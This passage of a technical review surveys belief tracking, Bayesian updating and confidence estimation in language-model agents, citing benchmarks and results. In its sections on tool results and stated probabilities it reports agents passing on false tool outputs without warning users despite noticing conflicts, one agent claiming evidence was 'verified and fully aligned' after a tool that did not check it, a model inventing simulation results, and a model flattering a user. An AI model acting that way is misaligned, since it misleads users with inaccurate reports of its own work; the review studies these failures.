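Agent-BRACE beat the trained ReAct agents by 27.5 and 25.1 points. Models trained to output an action with no written reasoning did better than ReAct, and Agent-BRACE beat them by only 14.5 points with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger one. On Cooking, the larger Agent-BRACE scored lower than the actions-only model and no better than the untrained one. It reached 82.0% on Cooking when trained without the judged rewards, so what it learned from those rewards on Quest may not have carried over to Cooking.

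Part of the advantage comes from a shorter prompt, because the transcripts of the ReAct and actions-only agents eventually exceeded the context limit. The labels also matter. When the agent could use only "confirmed" and "unknown", average success dropped to 68.3% for the smaller model and 65.3% for the larger.

Replacing the claims with a plain summary lowered success much further, to 39.4% and 45.3%, but the summarizer also had no reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is between the summarizer and a belief model that wrote labeled claims but stayed frozen while the policy trained, which reached 51.3% and 56.7%. In that comparison, the labeled claims added 11 or 12 points. Training the belief model alongside the policy added about 22 more.

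#### Are the labels calibrated?

To compute a Brier score, Singh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and had the judge decide which claims were true. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a run to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of "confirmed" claims grew from 21% to 52%. Giving every claim a probability of 50% would have earned a better score of 0.25. Singh and colleagues mistakenly describe 0.28 as below this baseline, which they attribute to random guessing.

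Much of the problem probably comes from converting "unknown" to a probability of 0, which treats a lack of evidence as certainty that the claim is false. The judge found 68% of the "unknown" claims true in the first few steps and 54% later. Each true claim labeled "unknown" adds 1 to the total before averaging, whereas a probability of 0.5 would have added 0.25. Some "unknown" claims may not be testable at all. For example, "the location of the cookbook is unknown" describes the agent's knowledge more than the world.

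The labels at the top of the scale are much more reliable. Claims labeled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, and "almost certain" ones at least 91%. The improvement during a run may therefore come mostly from the agent seeing more of the game and having more easy claims to make.

Most of the wrong labels were too cautious. Singh and colleagues argue that this is safer than overconfidence, since a cautious agent keeps looking for evidence. Caution may also slow the agent down. The larger Agent-BRACE took an average of 35 steps per game, compared with 30 for the actions-only model.

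### A probability distribution outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine (September 2026) updates the belief outside the language model. A short Python program runs the exact Bayes filter and writes the probability of each state into the prompt, next to a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards. The language model then chooses an action. The prompt leaves out the transcript, so two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt.

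Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined agent is a policy on beliefs in the sense of POMDP theory. The proof doesn't show that the policy is good, because the language model can still choose a bad action even when the belief is correct. The proof no longer applies if the model sees the raw history.

#### The tiger experiment

They tested the engine on the tiger problem with GPT-4o. In their version the agent gets one growl for free before its first decision, and the game ends when it opens a door. They compared three agents on the same 40 random seeds:

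| Agent | Correct door | Average return | Times it chose to listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless (sees only the latest observation) | 32 of 40 (80%) | −12.0 | 0 |
| Belief in prose | 32 of 40 (80%) | −12.0 | 0 |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 (95%) | +3.1 | 1.45 |

The prompt instructed the agent to maximize expected immediate reward. An agent that followed this instruction exactly would open a door once it had heard two more growls from one side than from the other. It would listen about 1.7 times on average before opening a door and would be right 97% of the time. GPT-4o came close to this when the correct probabilities were in its context.

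They planned to compare seven methods, but the cost of API calls limited them to these three. The abstract lists ReAct, but it was not one of the three, so the result doesn't show that the engine beats a ReAct agent. The difference of six games is also fairly weak evidence, since two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. When they ran the engine again with the same settings on 25 seeds, it was right in only 21 games, or 84%.

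The agent that wrote its belief in prose opened a door on its first turn in every game, so it never had a second growl to combine with the first. GPT-4o acted too early with this prompt, but the comparison can't show whether it would have combined the evidence correctly in prose.

A different test gives better evidence that the model uses the probabilities. When Chattopadhayay and Halder removed the correction step from the filter, the belief stayed at 0.5 no matter how many growls the agent heard. GPT-4o then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games, which is reasonable given a belief of 0.5.

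The engine had no clear advantage on a larger problem, where the agent had to break into a simulated network of six machines. Each machine was either vulnerable or secure, which makes 64 possible states. The prose agent had the highest average return, but the results varied so much that the three agents were statistically indistinguishable.

#### Giving ReAct agents a belief to consult

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested ReAct agents using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents can at any time query a belief maintained by an external program. In ALFWorld, the program starts by assigning equal probability to every place where the game could put an object. Each time the agent finds a place empty, the program rules it out and rescales the remaining probabilities.

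Agents that could query the belief and check whether a planned action was valid did better than the plain agents in every setting. Sonnet 4.6 could already solve most of ALFWorld and a science game unaided, so it became only slightly faster there. It improved substantially in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only what is in front of it.

A record of past observations alone helped less than the full belief. But the belief also contained facts about the game that the other agents lacked, so some of the benefit came from extra knowledge rather than from a better representation of uncertainty. In one task, Sonnet without the belief ran out of steps looking for an egg on shelves and in cabinets, where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it searched only the possible places and found the egg in the garbage can.

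In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects turned up in some places much more often than others. One group of agents received a list of possible places with probabilities, and another received the same list in random order without them. Both groups eventually reached similar success rates, but the agents with probabilities needed fewer steps. With four places, for example, the distribution used in the experiment would give probabilities of about 0.54, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.10. Searching from most to least likely would then take 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2.5 in random order.

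### Where do the states and probabilities come from?

The main objection to an exact filter is that someone has to supply a complete list of states and the probabilities $T$ and $O$. The tiger problem comes with both, but open-ended tasks don't. Kumar and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for each benchmark, which they acknowledge doesn't scale. Even if an airline agent only needed to know whether each of 300 flights was full, it would have to track $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, and the customer's possible wishes would add more.

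Wrong probabilities are also dangerous, because the filter will still produce precise numbers. Suppose it is set up to treat growls as 85% accurate when they are only 65% accurate. After two growls from the left, it gives a belief of 0.97 when the correct figure is 0.78. Opening the other door then loses nearly 15 points on average. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model of the environment is wrong.

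A missing state causes a different problem when the language model can't see the transcript. If a customer mentions traveling with a wheelchair and the list of states can't record this, the information never reaches the model that chooses the action. Kumar and colleagues' design avoids this because the agent keeps its transcript and consults the belief as it would any other tool. However, equal beliefs then no longer guarantee equal actions.

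#### Approximate and uncertain models

The number of states is the easier part of the objection to answer. If the flights fill up independently, the program can store 300 separate probabilities instead of $10^{90}$. If they don't, it can approximate the belief with a set of samples, as a particle filter does.

A Bayes-adaptive POMDP treats unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state. If the agent thinks that growls are equally likely to be 85% or 65% accurate, it tracks four possibilities, one for each combination of tiger position and accuracy. Two growls from the left raise its belief in "left" to 0.89, just under the threshold of 0.90, so it listens again. An agent certain of the 85% accuracy would have opened the door. Including unknown probabilities makes the belief cover many more possibilities, and exact updates soon become impractical.

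#### Having a language model write the model

In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the missing probabilities as code. Their system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten human demonstrations and a definition of what a state, an action and an observation look like. The language model writes four short programs, one each for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. The system checks these against the recorded data and sends failures back for repair. A particle filter maintains the belief, and a conventional planner chooses the actions. After each episode, the system adds the new data and repairs the programs again.

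POMDP Coder matched or beat every competing method on the tiger problem, another classic POMDP and five grid worlds. A language model that chose actions directly made less effective use of the same information. It often got stuck in loops and failed to learn that obstacles would block it. In a test with a real robot searching for an apple, POMDP Coder inferred from the demonstrations that the apple was always on a particular type of furniture, so the robot had fewer places to search.

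The check on the programs is weak, however, because it measures coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which a program gives a nonzero probability. In the tiger problem, a program in which growls are 85% accurate and one in which they are 60% accurate both have perfect coverage, so the score is no help in choosing between them. Curtis and colleagues tried measures that compare the probabilities, but found them more prone to overfitting. They acknowledge that coverage favors programs that spread probability too widely.

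The system also needs people to design the state representation, and it needs the true states after each episode. The true states were easy to get in the apple task, because finding the apple revealed where it was. An airline agent that books the wrong flight may never learn what the customer meant.

#### Having a language model propose the states

Agent-BRACE partly removes the need for a fixed list because its belief model writes its own claims, though the standard version must still cover set topics such as exits and inventory. Singh and colleagues also trained a version with a general prompt and no examples from GPT-5.4 mini. Its average success rate was 69.3%, ten points lower than the standard version but well above the trained ReAct agent's 54.2%. *Belief Memory* proposes keeping several candidate conclusions with probabilities and updating them as evidence arrives.

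When a language model proposes a list of hypotheses, it can leave out the true one. An omitted hypothesis has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it, because any likelihood multiplied by zero is zero. The Belief-State Engine catches some of these omissions because it flags for human review any observation that is impossible under every listed hypothesis. But if a wrong hypothesis explains the observation even poorly, the engine shifts probability to that hypothesis without a warning.

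## Do language models update beliefs correctly?

A program that runs a Bayes filter updates correctly by construction, provided its probabilities are right. Most agents have no such program and leave the updating to the language model. A correct update has to meet four conditions:

- Evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if it is false.
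- Order makes no difference when observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Two growls from the left and one from the right support the same belief in any order.
- A second report adds nothing if it only repeats the first.
- Beliefs do not drift predictably. An agent that expects to be surer of something tomorrow, on average, should already be surer today.

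The last condition is called the martingale property. If $h_t$ is the history so far and $b_t$ the current belief, then

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid h_t] = b_t$$

In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard one growl from the left has a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The next growl has a 74.5% chance of coming from the left, which would raise the belief to 0.97, and a 25.5% chance of coming from the right, which would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes average 0.85, so the belief is certain to change but its expected change is zero.

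### Two search results, one source

Suppose an airline agent has no idea whether a fare allows free changes, so its belief is 0.5. It searches the web, and two travel sites say that changes are free. Such sites are right 80% of the time, so one site's claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the second site copied the first, it would have made the same claim whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

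| Second site | Odds that changes are free | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Equally likely to have checked or copied | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Copied the first | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

With the payoffs of the tiger problem, an agent that mistook the copy for independent evidence would expect to gain 3.5 points by acting but would lose 12 on average. The error grows with every copy. Counting five copied pages separately would give a belief of 0.999, when the correct figure is still 0.80.

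To avoid this, the agent has to work out where each page got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts two pages as sharing a source if one reposts or paraphrases the other, or if both republish the same press release. It counts them as independent if each rests on its own interviews, measurements or data.

Many reports have errors that are related but not identical. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four recent models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt described how the reports were generated. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation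 is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies.

A common instruction is to count each source once, which is correct only when the reports are copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and the average squared distance between their answers and the correct belief rose by 0.044. The rule itself produces an error of this size, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. The strongest models could therefore combine related evidence correctly when they knew how it was related, but a search engine doesn't provide that information.

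Having several agents read the same document has a similar limit. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.72 between the agents' reading errors. Adding more readers can therefore average away only 28% of the variance in those errors, and none of the error in the document itself.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, its forecasts don't form a valid probability distribution. Someone could sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1.00, whichever outcome occurred. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models, for example by testing whether a model gave a narrower outcome a higher probability than a broader one that included it.

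When asked for each probability in a separate chat, the models gave contradictory answers in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule. When asked for all the related probabilities in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory answers in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The older Qwen 2.5 32B improved less. Newer models can therefore keep their probabilities consistent if their earlier answers are in the context. An agent that splits a task among several contexts loses this advantage unless it passes the probabilities between them.

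In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions not drift in a predictable direction. They found that models' predictions on simple synthetic data did drift this way, and concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The model received no new evidence, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of this drift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently. Fine-tuning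 the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones reduced the drift further.

Stable probabilities can be inaccurate, since a model that always answered 50% would never drift. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama's expected calibration error was 0.107 when it answered once in the usual way. Starting from five earlier answers reduced drift but raised the error to 0.197. Adding fine-tuning lowered it to 0.067.

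### Updates of the wrong size

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the updates that models made with the updates implied by their own probabilities. One item concerns a speaker's favorite author, who could be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is that the speaker prefers to read social observers. For two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they calculated

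$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

They took each probability from the model's token probabilities in a separate prompt. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two quantities, here over 6,460 comparisons:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected update | Updates in the right direction |
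|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. The coefficient doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved a third as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. The slope measures their size, and it should also be 1. With a slope of 0.46, evidence that should shift the odds by a factor of 4 shifts them by a factor of only 1.9, so a belief of 0.50 rises to 0.65 instead of 0.80.

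Some of this shortfall may come from the method. Imran and colleagues suspect the slope is low partly because the evidence phrases are much less probable as text than the names. They also tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no instruction training.

Larger models can also overreact. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicts the next. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $n$ heads in $t$ flips is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, which is 0.73 after 15 heads in 20 flips. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions were often too close to 0 or 1, while those of the smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5.

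Reasoning affects belief updating much more than model size does. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a game in which a model runs experiments to identify which of eight invented types a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact chance of every result. Without reasoning, five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, all ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true type than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When the newer models could reason first, their beliefs were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program.

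In a harder version, the correct belief had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct beliefs. So recent models can largely handle the arithmetic of updating if they can reason and run code. But ProteinWorld gave them the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which an agent usually lacks.

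### Beliefs that get worse over a long exchange

A model can weigh evidence sensibly when it arrives all at once but less well when it arrives bit by bit during a conversation. Samanta and colleagues tested this by giving models the same coin flips either in a single prompt or one per turn. The smaller models sometimes gave visibly different predictions in the two formats, and the difference shrank as model size increased.

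They also tested medical triage, in which a model judges how urgently a patient needs care. In one format it read the symptoms as a series of plain statements, and in the other it talked with a simulated patient who reported the same symptoms accurately. By the end of the conversation, five of the seven models assigned 5 to 17 points less probability to the correct urgency level than after reading the statements. The two largest showed no clear difference.

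In another task, the models judged who was at fault in personal disputes from Reddit. They were less likely to blame the person telling the story when they talked with that person than when they read the same facts. The bias was strongest before most of the relevant facts had come out, and the larger models corrected more of it as more evidence came in. The models' own replies may add to the bias because they stay in the transcript. In one case, Llama 3B told a poster who was at fault that they had done nothing wrong, and that reply was part of its input on every later turn.

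Newer models update beliefs better over several turns but still have limits. In Filbry and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The study measured consistency against the model's own estimates of how well each answer fit each animal, so it could not detect errors in those estimates. In the strategic games described earlier, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 updated less accurately as the games went on.

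### Tool results as evidence

A tool result should change an agent's belief according to how reliable the tool is, and the agent's earlier belief should keep its full weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured whether it does. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities before it sees a tool's answer $v$, and $p$ its probabilities afterward. For any other answer $y$, they fit

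$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the push from the tool result and $w$ is the weight of the earlier belief. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, all nine models they measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

In one of their examples, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a model begins with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of 127 over 137, then $w = 0.4$ reduces those odds to $99^{0.4}$, or about 6.3 to 1. A calculator result that favors 137 by a factor of 10 should leave the model confident in 127, but with the reduced odds it is enough to change the model's answer. The earlier belief had less weight when the number came from a tool than when a user stated it.

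The models often used answers that they could identify as wrong. On logic puzzles, they adopted 93–100% of the proposed solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran the broadest test of faulty tools, with 14 models. They rewrote web search results to give an outdated or easily confused answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. They also put a false claim into summaries from a second language model and changed the numbers returned by a code interpreter. These are the average rates at which agents repeated the false information in their final answers:

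| Tool | All cases | Cases the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% |

On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time. On the questions they could answer correctly on their own, they adopted it 33–40% of the time.

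Some of this trust is reasonable. Code interpreters rarely get sums wrong, so a Bayesian agent would usually prefer the interpreter's number to its own arithmetic. Search is also the right source for facts that change, and in this experiment every search could return the same false answer. Trust is harder to defend when the false answer had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, yet agents still adopted such answers 12.6% of the time.

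The agents also made almost no use of information about reliability. Six models received search results with reliability scores, along with an instruction to take the scores into account. They adopted false answers 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. The correction step needs this kind of score for $O$, and changing it from 0.95 to 0.10 should have had a large effect.

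The models had often detected the problem. When two Qwen models gave the interpreter's wrong number as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and contained the correct number 64–73% of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false information included a warning to the user.

Asking agents to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% in search, without reducing accuracy when the results were correct. Asking them to compare results with what they already knew lowered adoption to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

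#### When a bad result is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared misleading results with no results at all. Their ReAct-style agents answered HotpotQA questions using normal search results, no information, or paragraphs from the wrong pages. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer:

| Model | Normal results | No information | Wrong pages |
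|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

An irrelevant paragraph has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should leave a belief unchanged. An agent that updated correctly would have scored about as well with irrelevant paragraphs as with no information, but both models lost nearly all of their ability to answer.

Better evidence mostly reversed the damage. When Qwen received a misleading result early and normal results later, it scored 39.1, well above its score with no information. This suggests that the agent can abandon a false lead, but needs the environment to provide evidence that corrects it.

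It is unclear whether more capable models are better at deciding when to trust a tool. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items from the links between them. In that study, stronger agents deferred to the tool more, even though they had better alternatives of their own.

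An accurate result can also mislead an agent that misunderstands what the tool checks. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to assess conflicting, physically implausible evidence. It called a verification tool that did not check physical plausibility, then reported that the timestamps were verified and fully aligned.

### Do stated probabilities drive decisions?

In most of the tests of updating, researchers asked the model for probabilities or read its token probabilities. Those numbers may not reflect the beliefs that determine what the model does. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measure.

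Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) tested whether models' decisions reflect information that their stated probabilities leave out. Their test does not require knowing the model's goals. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate chat, they asked the same model to diagnose the patient or defer. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability but diagnoses only one group. If that group turns out to be ill more often than the other, the model's decisions reflect information missing from its stated probability.

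This happened in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, with GPT-5 tested at two levels of reasoning. The effect was usually small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose in nine of the 16 combinations, and they clearly violated this pattern in only one. Passing both tests would still not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, because a model that consistently misreported its beliefs could also pass.

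A larger model can form a better belief about a hidden fact than a smaller one but make a worse prediction from it. In another BayesBench task, models inferred which of four types a film viewer belonged to and predicted the viewer's next rating. Their answers were scored by distance from the Bayesian answer, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for no overlap. Between the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the distance fell from 61.4 to 45.4 for the viewer's type but rose from 28.1 to 53.0 for the rating. Some distance was unavoidable because the Bayesian program had more detail about each type than the models did, but this doesn't explain why the larger model's rating predictions were further off.

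The objection is weaker against the experiments with faulty tools because those experiments scored the agents' final answers. The models gave users the wrong number, whatever their underlying probabilities were.

### Can training improve updating?

The clearest gains come from training models to imitate correct updates. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies two versions of Gemma 2 9B that earlier researchers had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user preferred. One version learned from the users' true choices, and the other from the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which inferred the users' preferences from the same evidence and was sometimes wrong.

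The version trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices and about a third for the original model. This measure favors the first version because it was trained to match the program. But its mistakes were also more sensible, since it was more likely to prefer the program's second choice to its third. The order of the evidence made no significant difference to either trained version.

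The researchers could also decode more accurate beliefs about the user's preferences from the first version's activations. Transferring those beliefs into the other version improved its recommendations, but not to the first version's level. Training had therefore changed both the beliefs and how the model used them. The first version probably did better because the true choice often cannot be inferred after one or two rounds, while the program recommends what the evidence supports at that point.

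Training models to resist faulty tools has been less successful. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search results that were sometimes false. Preference training, which rewards resisting a false result over adopting it, reduced how often all three models adopted false results, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Training on examples of successful resistance raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6% and made it less accurate when the search results were correct.

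## Confidence in a single tool call or answer

Agents often give tool results the wrong weight, so an operator needs to know which of the agents' outputs to doubt. The simplest case is judging a single output, such as a tool call before it runs or an answer before the user sees it.

### Ways to score one output

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and these probabilities are the cheapest source of a confidence score. Suppose an airline agent writes a 12-token call to rebook a flight. Ten of the tokens have a probability of about 1. An opening quotation mark has 0.9, because another style of quotation mark would also work, and the date has 0.6. There are three common ways to turn these into one score:

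- The product is 0.54, which is the probability of the exact text.
- The lowest value is 0.60.
- The (geometric) average is 0.95. It is high because ten of the tokens were never in doubt.

Another approach is to have the model produce several outputs and measure how well they agree. ReAct's vote share works this way. Semantic entropy refines the idea by first grouping outputs that mean the same thing, so that "June 14" and "14 June" count as one answer. If $p(c)$ is the share of outputs in group $c$, or the share of probability the model gives them, then

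$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

If six of ten outputs are June 14 and four are June 15, the entropy is 0.67. The entropy is zero if all ten are the same date, even if that date is wrong.

The model can also state how sure it is, which is called verbalized confidence. In their survey, Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, which depend on the wording of the prompt and can shift toward what the user seems to want to hear. As with the stated probabilities discussed earlier, the number may not reflect what determines the model's answer.

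These methods need different kinds of access to the model:

| Score | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | One run |
| Self-evaluation: the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | One run and a short extra check |
| Agreement among $k$ outputs | Text only | $k$ runs |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | One run |
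| Probe on activations | The model's internals, and usually labeled examples | About one run |

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence in a tool call from the model's activations, by decoding an output at each intermediate layer. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal activations and often hide token probabilities too, so their users can often rely only on agreement between sampled answers and verbalized confidence.

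### When are two actions the same?

Agreement is harder to measure for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues point out that the text of an action does not determine what it does. Two different database queries can return the same rows, for example when one selects seats marked "free" and the other selects seats not marked "taken". Comparing their text would count the queries as disagreeing, although the agent would learn the same thing from either.

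Conversely, two identical calls to book a seat can have different effects, because the first may take the last seat and make the second fail. Whether two clicks on a web page are equivalent also depends on the goal. Two links to the same flight are interchangeable for someone checking the price, but perhaps not for someone collecting a discount from one of them.

An agent could settle some of these cases by running every candidate call and comparing the results. That is reasonable for read-only queries but not for cancellations or payments. If the agent samples whole runs instead, the differences between them reflect both the model's uncertainty and random variation in the environment.

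A practical compromise is to compare the structure of the calls, counting two as the same if they name the same function and pass it the same arguments, in any order. This ignores trivial differences in format, but it still treats the two seat queries as different and the two bookings as the same.

### A benchmark for function calls

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared confidence scores for tool calls. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a set of requests that come with descriptions of the available functions:

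| Split | Requests | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | Call the only function available |
| Multiple | 200 | Choose the right function from several |
| Parallel | 200 | Call a function more than once |
| Parallel-Multiple | 200 | Choose from several functions and make more than one call |
| Irrelevance | 240 | Make no call, because the available function can't help |

They tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote one call by always choosing its most probable next token, and ten more by sampling. They left out calls that no program could parse, since those would do no harm. From the Irrelevance split, they kept only the requests where the model had wrongly made a call. These are the average AUROCs for telling correct calls from incorrect ones:

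| Score | Four solvable splits combined | With Irrelevance added |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Product, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by exact text | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by structure | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.68 | 0.71 |
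| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The product of token probabilities beat every standard method that used samples, but its lead over the best of them was small. In a paired test across the eight models, the lead was significant only when Irrelevance was added to the solvable splits. On the solvable splits alone, sampling at a higher temperature eliminated the lead. The stronger argument against sampling is that it took longer without improving the ranking. Producing one call for every request took about 40 minutes in total for all eight models, while producing the ten samples took three hours.

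Sampling works better for ordinary questions than for function calls because the answers vary more. The average token in a function call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Ten sampled calls formed only 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for the answers. In one failure, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the value of a Rodin sculpture and added the year 1882, although the function has no such parameter. All the samples repeated the mistake, so they agreed perfectly, but the token "year" had a reduced probability, which lowered the product of the token probabilities.

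Grouping function calls by structure worked much better than the usual method for semantic entropy, in which a second language model judges whether two texts imply each other. In a test with one model, the usual method had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 when outputs had to match exactly to be grouped together.

Ye and colleagues also tried counting only the tokens that carry a decision, such as a function's name or an argument's value. In the rebooking example, this would drop the quotation mark and raise the product from 0.54 to 0.60. The change didn't significantly improve the ranking, but it reduced the product's calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. The lowest token probability was the best calibrated score, with an error of 0.075, or 0.053 when only those tokens were counted. The product underestimated the chance of being correct, and the average greatly overestimated it.

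An AUROC of 0.78 is useful but leaves many errors undetected. On Parallel-Multiple, withholding the 30% of calls with the worst scores raised accuracy from 79% on all calls to 86% on the rest. Out of every 100 calls, the 30 withheld would include about 11 of the 21 errors and 19 correct calls.

The benchmark covers single requests to fairly small models and doesn't test verbalized confidence. Where token probabilities are hidden, an operator can use scores based only on sampled text. These ranked calls nearly as well (an AUROC of 0.74 on the solvable splits) as scores that use token probabilities, but they need extra runs.

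#### Correcting the scores afterward

Recalibrating scores against past outcomes without changing their order would work for the product but not for self-evaluation, because accuracy did not rise steadily with the self-evaluation score. Calls that scored about 0.2 were right 75% of the time, those near 0.5 only 63%, and those near 0.8 about 90%.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents*, made an early attempt to use recalibration to improve an agent's choices. They found miscalibration in both the design of prompts and the selection of execution traces (records of candidate runs). Their method, ProbeCal, adjusts the model's internal probabilities to better reflect how effective a tool is, then uses them to choose prompts and traces. This consistently improved performance on tasks with tools.

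### Search raises confidence, code lowers it

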